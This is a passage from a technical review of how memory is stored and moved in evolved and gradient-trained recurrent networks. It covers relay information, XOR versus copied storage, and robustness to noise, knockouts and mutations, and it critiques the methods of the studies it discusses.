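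$$R_k = I(S_{t-k} : B_t \mid S_t)$$

Here $S_t$ stands for the current sensor readings and $B_t$ for the hidden nodes. For example, three nodes can form a chain in which the first copies a sensor, the second copies the first and the third copies the second. If the sensor shows a new random bit at every step, $R_1$ is 1 bit for the first node, $R_2$ is 1 bit for the second and $R_3$ is 1 bit for the third. All other values are 0. A table of these values shows where each memory is stored and how old it is.

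Such a table is harder to interpret when successive readings are related. In the block task, a node that holds only the previous reading will often appear to also hold the one before it, because both show the same block. Also conditioning on the readings in between would leave only the information specific to the older moment.

### Objective, mutation and selection

Even with the same architecture, the two groups of Hintze and Adami differed in more than whether they evolved. One difference is in what the training rewarded. Backpropagation minimised the squared error of the outputs. The genetic algorithm instead used the score

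$$W = 1.5^{wa}$$

where a is the number of trials classified correctly and w is 1 minus the average squared error. When w is close to 1, one more correct trial multiplies the score by about 1.5. With all 24 trials correct, raising w by 0.01 multiplies it by only 1.1. The evolved networks were therefore under strong pressure to get the classification right and much weaker pressure to make the outputs precise. An evolutionary run scored on squared error alone would show whether this affects information transfer.

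Mutation can also change weights that have no effect on performance, whereas backpropagation doesn't move a weight that has no effect on the error. The network has about 450 weights, so each copy has four or five altered ones on average. Over 2,000 generations, each weight changes about 20 times along a line of descent. If the changes add up and the weight doesn't affect selection, it typically ends up about 1.4 away from its starting value, since $\sqrt{20 \times 0.1} \approx 1.4$. This drift may change the measured transfer.

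The final weights nevertheless looked much alike. The two cumulative distributions differed by at most 0.019. This difference was statistically significant, but 50 networks with 256 recurrent weights each provide enough data to detect very small differences. The evolved networks had somewhat more weights at zero, which Hintze and Adami take as a sign that genetic algorithms are better at switching off connections. Random drift would move unused weights away from zero, so the surplus suggests that selection kept some of them there.

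Selection may also favour robustness. A network's line of descent continues only if its mutated copies work, so among networks with equal scores, those that tolerate random changes to their weights tend to leave more successful descendants. Ordinary backpropagation has no equivalent pressure. This difference could explain why the evolved networks do best with larger sets of nodes and tolerate noise in their weights better. Gradient training with random noise added to the weights would create a similar pressure. If such training moved the peak from sets of two to sets of three, the cause would be exposure to random changes rather than some other feature of evolution.

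### Initial weights and stopping time

Backpropagation may leave much of the starting network in place. *Task success in trained spiking neural network models coincides with emergence* describes an extreme case in spiking networks, whose nodes communicate by brief pulses. When the researchers initially trained these networks by backpropagation through time without additional constraints, the recurrent weights did not change. The networks had become reservoirs, which means they solved the task by changing how the outputs read the activity produced by the original recurrent connections. Training such a network changes how it uses its memory but not how that memory is distributed, which depends on the random starting weights.

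The same group also evolved spiking networks, and Qu (2024) presented the work at a conference as *Evolutionary algorithms support recurrent plasticity in spiking neural network models*. This time the recurrent connections did change between the first and last generations. The researchers concluded that the reservoir was a consequence of backpropagation and not the best solution. However, the evolved networks had a different task, so the comparison changed both the training method and the task. Mutation also alters connections whether or not the change is useful. Comparing the evolved connections with those of a population that mutated without selection would show how much of the change improved performance.

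The starting weights might also matter in Hintze and Adami's experiment, but their paper describes them inconsistently. The methods section names the Kaiming scheme, while a figure caption names the Xavier scheme, which scales the random weights differently. For the gradient-trained networks, the methods section also describes plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses one step size for all the weights, while the discussion names Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that the optimiser could affect their conclusions, although they expect a similar difference with other settings.

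Stopping time may also be a cause. Training lasted 2,000 generations or 5,000 epochs, long enough for all 50 networks in each group to succeed, so those that succeeded early probably continued to change. A network trained by backpropagation can classify every trial correctly and still reduce its squared error. An evolving network can do the same while its less important weights drift. The two groups give the same number of correct answers but may differ in squared error and in how long they trained after solving the task. Measuring transfer entropy throughout training, and comparing networks at the same squared error, would show whether the peaks at two and three are stable or depend on when training stopped.

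### The same picture from an evolved and a gradient-trained network

The contrast between training methods looks much starker in a study of networks that draw pictures. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. Each network draws one image by taking each pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputting the pixel's colour. Each hidden node's responses across all positions also form an image, so researchers can see what that node contributes.

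Picbreeder users saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. The algorithm, NEAT, evolved the weights, the connections and the mathematical function of each node, and could build larger networks from smaller ones. One line of images led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the network that draws it as a conventional layered network that performs exactly the same calculation. They then gave the layered network new random weights and trained it by stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the skull's pixels. The evolved and trained networks produce effectively identical images.

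In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Particular nodes correspond to the overall shape of the skull and to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The gradient-trained network has 12 layers before its output layer, and none of them seems to represent the two sides as symmetric. Its hidden nodes show a mix of patterns, many of which look little like a skull.

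Kumar and colleagues also varied individual weights and watched how the image changed. In the evolved network, some weights had recognisable effects, such as changing the height of the mouth or making the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, every weight produced meaningless distortions. They found the same general pattern for two other Picbreeder images, and when they gave the gradient-trained networks a standard activation function. They also combined the nodes' responses in different ways, but found no hidden order.

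Kumar and colleagues call the disorganised kind of storage a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured when the network has several separate mechanisms for what could be a single one, such as different circuits for the two sides of a symmetric face. It is entangled when functions that should be independent affect each other. Fracture is therefore closer to redundancy than to fragmentation as Bohm and colleagues define it, since a highly fragmented memory may be stored only once. Entanglement resembles the overlap between features within nodes, although Kumar and colleagues assess it from changes in the image and do not calculate shared information.

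Kumar and colleagues expect evolutionary algorithms to produce fractured representations too, especially when they optimise for a single fixed goal, so they do not attribute the difference to evolution itself. Picbreeder had no such goal. Its users followed whatever looked interesting, and an image could survive because its variations were attractive. That favours networks in which a small change to a weight has an orderly effect on the picture. Stochastic gradient descent trained the network to match a finished image pixel by pixel, and the score did not depend on how the image would respond to changes in the weights.

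The comparison was also less equal than the shared layout suggests, because evolution built the skull network up gradually from simpler ones, whereas gradient descent started with the full layered network and random weights. When Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the original evolved architectures, it failed to reproduce the images. Separating the effect of the goal from that of the optimiser would require evolving weights in the same layered network with the finished skull as a fixed target.

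The study has no memory task, and its networks carry no state from one moment to the next. The same evolutionary procedure produced all four perfect n-back brains, which behaved identically but differed inside. A difference in organisation therefore doesn't by itself imply a difference in training method.

### Gradient training for logic gates

Gradient descent can now train networks of logic gates as well as networks of continuous nodes. Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) made this possible in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* by replacing each gate with a continuous version during training.

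A gate with two binary inputs has four possible input patterns, and its output for each can be 0 or 1, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible gates. During training, each position in the network holds a weighted mixture of all 16. The inputs can be any values between 0 and 1, and arithmetic formulas stand in for the logical operations:

$$\text{AND}(a,b) = ab, \qquad \text{XOR}(a,b) = a + b - 2ab$$

With inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, AND gives 0.18 and XOR gives 0.74. A mixture of 30 per cent AND with 70 per cent XOR gives 0.57. This output changes smoothly with the percentages, so backpropagation can adjust them. After training, each position keeps only the gate with the highest percentage, and the network runs on ordinary binary logic. Petersen and colleagues wanted speed, and their networks classified more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on a single processor core.

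Their networks were feedforward. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Bührer, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) presented the first recurrent version, for sequence-to-sequence tasks. This version combines logic gates with a state that persists from step to step, so it resembles a Markov brain much more closely than an RNN or an LSTM does.

Markov brains still differ in important ways from the networks that Petersen and colleagues train. Gates in a Markov brain can have four inputs, and there are 65,536 possible functions of four binary inputs even with a single output. A mixture of all of them at every position would be impractical, although several layers of two-input gates can compute any of these functions within one time step. Evolution also chooses the wiring of a Markov brain along with its gates, whereas the method of Petersen and colleagues learns only the mixture of gates.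 Researchers later worked on optimising the connections too.

Recurrence makes the switch from mixtures to single gates riskier. A network that passed on 0.57 during training has to pass on 0 or 1 afterwards, and any resulting error can feed back at every later step. *On the Stability and Realizability of Recurrent Polynomial Surrogate Ternary Logic Gate* (2026) notes that Bührer and colleagues do not address the fragility of such networks, and proposes a recurrent version with three logical values instead of two.

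These networks allow a fairer test of the training method. A researcher could fix the wiring of a recurrent logic network with eight binary hidden nodes, evolve its gates in some runs and train them by gradient descent in others, then calculate fragmentation on the n-back task. XOR gates would be available to both methods, so any difference in encryption couldn't result from only one method having access to them.

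The formula for XOR suggests that gradient descent might select XOR gates less often. Increasing a by a small amount changes the output by $1 - 2b$ times that amount, which is 0 when b is 0.5. A continuous XOR gate therefore sends no error signal back to one input while the other is still at 0.5, whereas an AND gate sends back half the signal. Evolution avoids this problem because it tests complete binary gates and can turn one into an XOR by mutation. If gradient-trained logic networks encrypted their memories less often than evolved ones, this weak signal early in training would be a plausible cause.

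## Relay nodes in gradient-trained RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs

The experiments that compared evolution with backpropagation on a memory task used simple RNNs. In 2025 Hintze, Najam and Schossau trained RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs by gradient descent on the same two memory tasks. They asked which nodes carry a remembered feature from the input to the answer, and whether the feature stays in those nodes while the network waits to respond. The study included no evolved networks, so it compares architectures but cannot compare training methods.

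### Relay information

The measure they used, relay information, comes from Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, who developed it for networks without memory. A hidden node may hold information about the input that never affects the output. Relay information therefore counts only what the input, the output and a chosen set of hidden nodes have in common:

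$$I_R = H(X_{in};X_{out};Y_R|Y_0)$$

- $X_{in}$ is the feature in the input, such as whether a block is large.
- $X_{out}$ is the network's answer about that feature.
- $Y_R$ is the set of hidden nodes under test.
- $Y_0$ is the set of all the other hidden nodes.

The H with semicolons stands for the information common to three variables, here with the state of $Y_0$ already known.

The derivation starts from a network with one hidden layer. The input can influence the output only through that layer, so the information shared by the input, the output and the whole layer equals the mutual information between input and output. Hintze and Adami then divide the layer into $Y_R$ and $Y_0$ to measure how much of this information passes through $Y_R$. They condition on $Y_0$ to exclude the contribution of nodes that copy a relay node without passing anything on.

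Writing out the formula makes it easier to interpret:

$$I_R = I(X_{in}:X_{out}|Y_0) - I(X_{in}:X_{out}|Y_R,Y_0)$$

If the hidden nodes together determine the output, the last term is 0. Relay information is then the information that input and output still share once the nodes outside the set, $Y_0$, are known. For a network that always answers correctly, this equals the remaining uncertainty about the feature given $Y_0$. A set therefore has high relay information when the other nodes contain little information about the feature. If eleven nodes together determine the block's size, the twelfth has a relay information of 0, even if it also encodes the size.

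A recurrent network keeps receiving new inputs, so its hidden nodes are not always the only link between input and output. Hintze and colleagues avoid this problem by testing the networks after the last informative input, when the inputs are blank and the output has to come from the stored state. But an LSTM with 12 nodes has 12 cell values and 12 hidden values, and the published LSTM matrices have only 12 columns, so part of an LSTM's memory may lie outside the nodes they measured.

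### Removing nodes one at a time

Instead of testing all 4,095 sets of 12 nodes, as fragmentation analysis may have to, Hintze and Adami use a greedy search:

1. Put all the nodes in $Y_R$ and leave $Y_0$ empty.
2. Try moving each node in $Y_R$ to $Y_0$ and calculate the relay information of the nodes that remain.
3. Permanently move the node whose removal costs the least.
4. Repeat until only one node is left in $Y_R$.

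The first round takes 12 calculations, the second 11, and so on down to 2 in the last, for a total of 77. For a network with 20 hidden nodes, the search took about 30 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with about 24 hours for testing every set.

Each node's score is the total relay information lost up to and including its removal. If relay information falls from 1 bit to 0.9, 0.6 and 0 as three nodes are removed in turn, their scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 1. The search runs separately for each feature, so three features and 12 nodes give a matrix of scores with three rows and 12 columns.

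This matrix resembles the representation matrix used for smearedness, but its entries mean something different. In a network that always answers correctly, a node's score is the information held jointly by that node and all the nodes removed before it. The last node removed always receives the total, even if it holds little information by itself.

Hintze and Adami tested the method on networks that recognise handwritten numerals. As a control, they built a network from ten smaller ones, each with two hidden nodes and trained to recognise a single numeral. The method correctly identified the two relay nodes for each numeral. In an ordinary network with 20 hidden nodes, trained on all ten numerals at once, the relay information was not arranged in this orderly way.

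In a comparison with an exhaustive search, fewer than 0.9 per cent of the sets held at least as much information as the greedy choice. The greedy search is a good approximation, although 0.9 per cent of about a million sets is still more than 9,000.

Their proof that the search works, provided no information is stored redundantly, is incomplete. It shows that removing a group of nodes loses at least as much information as removing the single node whose removal loses the least. A greedy search also requires that the pair whose removal loses the least information includes that node, and the proof doesn't show this.

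To calculate entropies, Hintze and Adami sort each hidden node's continuous values into two groups with k-means clustering, which places each value with the nearer of two group averages. In their 2022 study, they split the values at the median. If a node's value is near 0.9 in nine cases out of ten and near −0.9 in the tenth, k-means separates the two levels and gives the node an entropy of 0.47 bits. A median split would divide the larger group and give the node an entropy of one bit. The 2025 paper does not state its rule for hidden values, but it cites the 2023 paper for the method, so the rule is probably the same.

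Two groups are too few to capture one kind of storage that Hintze and colleagues describe. They imagine a node with four values, −1, −0.2, 0.2 and 1, where the sign gives a block's brightness and the distance from zero gives its size. If the four values are equally common, k-means separates the negative values from the positive ones, which preserves the brightness but loses the size.

### What the ranking shows for copies and XOR pairs

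Two small examples, which neither paper works through, show how to read the scores. A network has two hidden nodes, A and B, and its input and output both equal the same stored bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Since A and B together determine the bit, relay information equals the uncertainty about the bit that remains once $Y_0$ is known.

Suppose A and B are both copies of the bit. If either node moves to $Y_0$, its state reveals the bit, so relay information drops to 0. Now suppose the bit is the XOR of A and B. If A moves to $Y_0$, its state reveals nothing about the bit, so relay information stays at 1 bit, although B alone reveals nothing either. The table compares these cases with a network that stores the bit in one node and doesn't use the other.

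| | Two copies | XOR pair | One storage node and one unused node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay information with both nodes in $Y_R$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the first removal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the first node removed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the second node removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The XOR pair and the single storage node receive identical scores. A ranking with one high score can therefore mean that the memory is concentrated in that node or that the node is half of an XOR pair. A node with a score of 0 may still be important, because the network needs both members of an XOR pair. Which member gets the high score is arbitrary, since removing either one first causes no loss. When two nodes hold copies of the same memory, both receive a full score, although the network needs only one of them.

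The 2023 paper is inconsistent on this point. Its proof uses the information between a set of nodes and the output, without conditioning on $Y_0$. With that measure, removing one copy loses no information and removing one member of an XOR pair loses the whole bit, which is the reverse of what the formula gives. The printed algorithm conditions on $Y_0$ before adding the tested node to it, so in the first round it agrees with the proof and not with the formula. Hintze and Adami also call information encrypted if removing any node of a set reduces relay information to zero, but under their formula copied information fits that definition.

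The choice of version affects how one of their findings should be interpreted. In the ordinary numeral network, many high-scoring nodes could be removed from the full set with little loss of relay information, which Hintze and Adami took as evidence of redundancy. If they used the formula as written, a small loss means that the node provides little information by itself, which suggests joint storage rather than redundancy. Readers can check which version produced the results in Hintzelab's public code, *Entropy Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*. The 2025 paper describes moving each tested node to $Y_0$, which matches the formula.

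Partial information decomposition could distinguish the cases, because it classifies copies as redundant and XOR pairs as synergistic. *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables* (2021) applies it to pairs of hidden nodes in trained RNNs, with the network's output as the target, and calculates each node's average unique and synergistic information. In some networks, individual nodes carried more unique than synergistic information.

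### Three architectures, two tasks and six delay conditions

In the memory task of Hintze and colleagues, a network monitors three sensors and later reports whether each one deviated upward or downward from its mean, so it has to store three separate bits. In the block task, the network senses a moving block and later reports its size, direction and brightness, which requires combining readings from several sensors and time steps. Unlike the agents in block catching, the network can't move.

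After the informative inputs, the network received blank inputs before it had to answer. The delay was fixed at 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps, or varied at random from 1 to 5. Every network had 12 recurrent nodes and three outputs. The researchers trained 20 networks for each combination of architecture, task and delay condition, 720 in total, using the Adam optimiser on squared error.

The researchers trained each network until it reached 98 per cent accuracy and replaced any that had not done so after 2,000 epochs. All the networks they analysed were therefore good at the task, but if one architecture failed more often, its remaining networks would be a more selective sample. With the same number of nodes, a GRU also has three times as many recurrent weights as an RNN, and an LSTM has four times as many.

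### How the features are distributed

To count the nodes involved in each feature, Hintze and colleagues again used k-means clustering to divide the entries of the relay matrix into high and low. In all three architectures and both tasks, features were spread over several nodes. Some nodes carried more than one feature.

The accumulated scores can make these counts too high or too low. Several nodes with faint traces of a feature can hold a lot of information together, so the later ones may count as involved even though each holds little. An XOR pair may count as a single node. The finding that features occupy several nodes is still plausible, because a feature stored in only one node would give only that node a high score. The exact number of nodes is less reliable.

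The networks were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Sardar, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that dropout increased smearing in networks without memory. It might do the same in recurrent networks, but Hintze and colleagues did not test this.

### Movement during the delay

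To follow each bit over time, Hintze and colleagues presented the three bits of the memory task at steps 4, 7 and 10 of a 15-step sequence and calculated the relay matrix at every step. In the GRU and LSTM they show, a bit took about three steps to settle and then stayed in the same nodes. In the RNN, a bit's location kept changing from step to step.

The same difference appeared across the 20 networks of each type. On both tasks, the relay matrices from different time steps were more strongly correlated in GRUs and LSTMs than in RNNs. Hintze and colleagues describe GRU and LSTM memories as localised, which here means that they stay in place, not that each occupies a single node. (The shifting memories of evolved LSTMs were a different phenomenon, because they moved over generations and not within a trial.)

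Memories clearly moved only in RNNs trained with one fixed delay. When the delay varied at random during training, RNNs kept information in place much as GRUs and LSTMs did. Architecture alone therefore can't explain the movement, although Hintze and colleagues call it a characteristic feature of RNNs.

A ring of three nodes shows why the delay might matter. Suppose each node copies the previous one, with weights strong enough to stop the bit from fading. A bit that starts in node 1 is in node 2 after one step, in node 3 after two, and back in node 1 after three. If the output reads node 3, the network is correct after 2, 5 and 8 steps, but not after 3 or 4. Training with a fixed delay of 2 would not penalise this arrangement, but training with random delays from 1 to 5 would, because the same output weights have to read the bit after any of those delays. A node that copies itself meets this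 requirement easily because the bit stays in the same place.

Even with a random delay, node activity can change during the delay without affecting the output. In *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020), the activity of an RNN trained with randomly varying delays still changed throughout the delay, though the changes became slower.

The information also moves less haphazardly than Hintze and colleagues suggest when they write that it tends to diffuse randomly in RNNs. With fixed weights and blank inputs, the same hidden state always leads to the same next state. The networks answered with at least 98 per cent accuracy, so the bits reliably reached nodes from which the correct outputs could be computed.

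Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, found that small changes in training affect how an RNN bridges a delay. They trained more than 35,000 RNNs on memory tasks. In a simplified task, the network had to keep its output at 0 for a set time and then switch it to 1. Some networks used slow points, states where activity changes very slowly. Others developed limit cycles, in which activity repeats the same loop.

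Low learning rates (small weight changes at each training step) favoured slow points, and higher ones favoured limit cycles. Adding a 30-millisecond period after the response made limit cycles much more common. One network formed slow points early in training and later replaced them with a limit cycle. The two mechanisms produced similar sequences of activity during the trial and differed visibly only after it ended.

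According to *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021), Orhan and colleagues also found both steady and shifting activity in trained RNNs, depending on the task and the training settings. Hintze and colleagues did not vary settings such as the learning rate. They argue that no single setting would be likely to remove smearing, but that argument doesn't cover the movement of memories. A different learning rate might change how much RNN memories move, even with the same fixed delay.

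Some of the apparent movement could also come from the scoring method. If an RNN stores a bit as an XOR pair, a tiny change in the estimates can shift all the credit from one node to the other between steps, even though the storage hasn't changed. Calculating the plain information in single nodes and pairs at each step would show whether this happens.

### Performance at other delays

Hintze and colleagues tested every network with delays from 0 to 9 steps. No network had been trained with delays of 0 or of 6 to 9 steps. The researchers expected networks trained with a fixed delay to do best at that delay and much worse at others, and networks trained with random delays to generalise better. They present the results as graphs, and in the text they state only these expectations and give no figures for how far accuracy fell.

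The ring example gives a reason to expect networks whose memory moves to generalise poorly, since a moving bit is in the right place only at certain times. But an RNN could also generalise poorly without any movement, if it kept its memory in place for five steps and lost it at the seventh because the values faded. The comparison would be more informative if it related each network's accuracy at new delays to how much its memory moved.

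### Knocking out the relay nodes

Hintze and colleagues tested whether the identified nodes matter to behaviour by knocking out groups of hidden nodes once all the information had arrived. They preferred this to adding noise because LSTM cell values have no fixed range, so the same amount of noise would disturb an LSTM and an RNN differently. They first knocked out all 12 nodes, then smaller and smaller groups, keeping the nodes that ranked highest for one chosen feature. Each time, they measured the network's accuracy on all three features.

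Large knockouts reduced accuracy on all three features. Smaller ones reduced accuracy on the chosen feature more than on the other two, in all three architectures and both tasks. The other two features serve as a control because the number of missing nodes is the same for all three. Accuracy on them often fell too, as expected when nodes carry several features. Removing nodes that did not rank as relays for a feature had no significant effect on accuracy for that feature.

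These results agree with those from the earlier knockout experiments on numeral networks. In a regression that also accounted for the number of nodes removed, Hintze and Adami found that relay information explained at least 75 per cent of the variation in knockout damage in the control network and at least 45 per cent in the ordinary one.

Knocking out low-ranked nodes has little effect, which is also some evidence against widespread XOR storage in the recurrent networks. When two nodes store a memory as an XOR, one of them can rank at the bottom, but knocking it out would still destroy the memory. The published results are averages over 20 networks, so they could hide a few such pairs.

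Hintze and colleagues also checked one RNN with principal component analysis, plotting the 12 hidden values in the two directions where they vary most. The plot showed a separate cluster for each of the eight combinations of three bits. They report that removing low-ranked nodes first made the clusters clearer than removing nodes in random order. They measured the separation with three scores. They treat a higher Davies–Bouldin score and a lower Calinski–Harabasz score as better, the reverse of the standard definitions, so only the third, the silhouette score, is straightforward to interpret.

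The knockout experiments used networks trained with random delays, where RNN memories mostly stay in place, so they don't confirm that memories move in RNNs trained with a fixed delay. A direct test would knock out the same nodes at different steps of the delay. If a bit is in nodes 1 to 3 at one step and nodes 4 to 6 at the next, knocking out nodes 1 to 3 should destroy it at the first step and do much less damage at the second. *Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* describes interventions of this kind, limited to particular time windows, in RNNs that had to respond to changes of context. In those RNNs, the circuit that held the memory stayed stable during a change while a separate gating circuit reorganised.

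## Whether spread-out information makes a network fragile

Besides knocking out nodes, researchers have fed networks false sensor readings, disturbed their weights and mutated their genomes. Networks that spread information widely did worse in some of these experiments and better in others. The results conflict less than they seem to, because "distributed" can mean either that information is copied across nodes or that it is split among them, and because storage that withstands one kind of damage may not withstand another.

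### Copies and XOR splits under random failure

Suppose each node fails independently with probability 0.1, and a failed node gives no signal, so the rest of the network can ignore it. A bit in one node disappears with probability 0.1. If three nodes hold copies, the bit disappears only when all three fail, which has a probability of 0.1³ = 0.001. If the network splits the bit three ways by XOR, it needs all three nodes to recover it, so the probability of losing it is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. For k nodes that each fail with probability p, the chances of losing the bit are

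$$P_{\text{copies}} = p^k, \qquad P_{\text{XOR}} = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

More copies make the bit safer, while more pieces put it at greater risk.

Copies help less when a faulty node gives the wrong value instead of giving no signal. If each node flips with probability 0.1 and the network takes a majority vote among three copies, the vote is wrong when two or three flip, which happens with probability 0.028. A three-way XOR is wrong when one or three nodes flip (two flips cancel out), which happens with probability 0.244.

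| How the network stores the bit | Overlap between nodes | Fragmentation | Chance of losing it if nodes fall silent | Chance of error if nodes flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one node | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| As three copies | 3 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| As a three-way XOR | 0 | 3 | 0.271 | 0.244 |

The most robust arrangement in the table has the highest overlap between nodes, and the most fragile has the highest fragmentation. Knowing that a memory is distributed therefore doesn't help predict its robustness unless one also knows whether overlap or fragmentation is high.

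Overlap between features, by contrast, makes losses rarer but larger. When each node fails independently with probability 0.1 and three features each have their own node, the network loses at least one feature with probability 0.271. If a single continuous node holds all three, the network loses all of them together with probability 0.1. The average loss is 0.3 features either way, but a task that requires every feature fails less often when the features share a node.

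### Lost nodes and graceful degradation

According to an older claim, distributed storage makes neural networks robust because performance declines gradually as nodes fail, a property called graceful degradation. This property depends on redundancy. Suppose 15 nodes each match a stored bit three times out of four, with independent errors, and the network takes a majority vote. The vote is right 98 per cent of the time with all 15 nodes, 95 per cent with nine, and 84 per cent with three. If the 15 nodes instead stored the bit as an XOR, losing any one of them would reduce the network to guessing.

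Hintze and Adami also contrast the gradual losses in the macaque recordings with what they call cryptic encoding, in which information could disappear suddenly once a few key neurons were lost.

Hintze, Najam and Schossau found that knocking out larger groups of nodes did more damage. This result is compatible with graceful degradation but does not establish it, because they averaged accuracy over 20 networks. The average curve would also be smooth if each network collapsed suddenly at a different point. Individual curves would show whether each network declined gradually.

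### Noisy sensors

Sensor noise gives the network false information to store. Copying that information doesn't protect against the error, because every copy of a false reading is also false. Combining readings from several moments helps more, as does ignoring sensors that don't matter at the time. If each reading is wrong with probability 0.1, the majority of three independent readings is wrong with probability 0.028, even if the network then stores the result in a single node.

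In their 2018 comparison of evolved networks, Hintze and colleagues tested robustness by giving each sensor a probability p, at every step, of showing a random bit instead of the true reading. A random bit is right half the time, so with p = 0.1 about six of the 128 readings in a trial (four sensors over 32 steps) are wrong, or 5 per cent. They tested each network 20 times at each noise level and averaged its performance. Markov brains were the most robust, followed by LSTMs and then RNNs, the reverse of their order in smearedness. They concluded that smearing makes networks vulnerable to noise.

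They also plotted robustness against smearedness for individual networks, but fitted the regression line only to the averages of the three architectures. Three averages can be ranked in six orders, so two unrelated rankings would be exact opposites one time in six. Evolving more networks would make each average more precise, but the line would still be fitted to three points.

A more serious problem is that the architectures differ in much more than smearedness. Every hidden node in an RNN reads every sensor, so one false reading can disturb all of them at once. In a Markov brain, noise in a sensor doesn't affect a gate that doesn't read it until another gate passes the error on. The RNN's full wiring also spreads information across its nodes, so it could cause both the smearing and the fragility without either causing the other.

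The relationship could even run the other way within a single architecture. RNNs as a group could be more smeared and less robust than Markov brains, while the RNNs with the most copies were the most robust RNNs. Running a separate regression for each architecture on the plotted data would show whether this happens. The plot also includes networks that did not play perfectly. If robustness is average performance under noise, as its published graph suggests, these networks score lower partly because they are worse at the task. This would affect LSTMs most, since only 16 per cent of them played perfectly.

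Hintze and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that dense storage may also explain catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one. They reason that new information would overlap with the old.

### Noise during evolution or training

None of the networks in the 2018 test had encountered sensor noise while they were evolving. Kirkpatrick tested Markov brains both with and without such experience, as part of a study of whether rewarding representation (R) has hidden costs. His genetic algorithm used the score

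$$W = 1.10^{\,C-I}\left(1 + \frac{R}{R_{\max}}\right)$$

where C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions and $R_{\max}$ is 3 bits. A control group evolved without the term in brackets.

Rewarding R made no significant difference to the robustness of brains that had evolved without noise. The test used brains from 800 runs and noise levels from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01. When noise was also present during evolution, brains evolved with the reward performed significantly better than the controls. Kirkpatrick suggests that R gave selection a second signal when noise made the task score less reliable, or that it favoured agents that gathered more observations.

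He did not measure smearedness in these brains, so the experiment concerns the amount of information and not its distribution. It is weak evidence against the idea that storing more information makes a brain fragile. Rewarding R generally raises R, and the smearedness sums tend to rise with total R, yet robustness did not fall. Measuring the two groups would show whether smearedness had increased.

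Noise can also change how a network organises its information. According to *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, training with noise adds three pressures to the original objective: fewer active neurons, a wider margin between a neuron's on and off states, and more specialised weights. Small disturbances don't affect a neuron that is usually far below its threshold, so noise favours neurons that stay off unless they are needed. Sparse activity may therefore result from noise as well as protect against it. Sparse here means that few neurons are active at a time, which is not the same as storing each feature in few nodes.

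The noise a network was trained or evolved with can affect a robustness test in another way. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) reports that continuous-time RNNs performed best with some noise, typically at the level used in training, and not with none, as one would expect. Testing the robustness of networks that trained or evolved without noise therefore partly measures how far the test conditions differ from those in training. The three architectures might have ranked differently in the 2018 test if they had all evolved with noisy sensors.

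### Perturbed weights

Hintze and Adami compared robustness to weight changes in evolved and gradient-trained RNNs with the same architecture. They took groups of 1 to 15 source nodes and disturbed the weights from each group to one target node. At every step they added a random offset between 0 and an upper limit, which they raised from 0 to 4 over 21 levels. They measured loss as the fraction of its undisturbed performance that a network lost on average over the levels, so a network that kept 70 per cent would have a loss of 0.3.

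When Hintze and Adami disturbed the weights from larger groups, evolved networks lost less performance than gradient-trained ones. They attribute this to redundancy in larger groups.

However, their experiment did not test for copies, and the peak in information per node at groups of three suggests joint storage more than redundancy. Unused connections could also explain the smaller losses. The evolved networks had somewhat more weights at zero, and if more of their nodes contributed nothing to the answer, a randomly chosen target would more often be one the network didn't need. Selection for tolerance of mutations is another possible cause.

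The offsets were never negative, so they shifted the weights upward as well as adding noise. At the highest level, the average shift was 2, about six times the size of a typical mutation during evolution (0.32). With many source nodes, a disturbance this large could disrupt the target node almost completely. The results for large groups may therefore measure how well a network tolerates one faulty node rather than slightly inaccurate weights.

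### Mutated genomes

A mutation in the genome is permanent, so it affects the network throughout every trial. Bohm and colleagues asked whether brains with a more complex flow of information are more vulnerable to such changes. They used Markov brains and RNNs that had evolved to play block catching perfectly, and measured complexity by counting the arrows in each brain's flow diagram for the whole trial. From each brain they produced 100 mutants, at the same mutation rates as during evolution, and calculated

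$$\text{robustness} = \frac{\text{average score of the mutants}}{\text{score of the original brain}}$$

In both architectures, brains with more arrows lost more of their performance. The trend held but was less significant when the researchers included brains that did not play perfectly.

An alternative explanation for Markov brains is that complex ones may suffer more simply because mutations hit more of their genes. Every site in the genome has a 0.5 per cent chance of changing each time it is copied, so a genome of 5,000 sites has about 25 changes per copy. Many of these may fall outside the genes and do nothing, but a brain with more gates has more genes, so more of the changes affect it.

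This can't explain the result for RNNs, because evolution changes the values of an RNN's weights but not their number. With four sensors, eight hidden nodes and two outputs, every RNN in the block-catching experiment had 120 weights and 10 constant offsets. Complex and simple RNNs therefore have the same number of coding sites and receive the same number of mutations on average. The extra damage in the complex RNNs must come from greater sensitivity to those mutations.

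That sensitivity doesn't have to come from splitting information between nodes, because some weights matter more than others. The RNNs turn each hidden value into 0 or 1 between steps, so changing a small weight often doesn't change the result. A simple RNN may have many such weights, while a complex one relies on more of its weights, even if it stores each feature in a single node.

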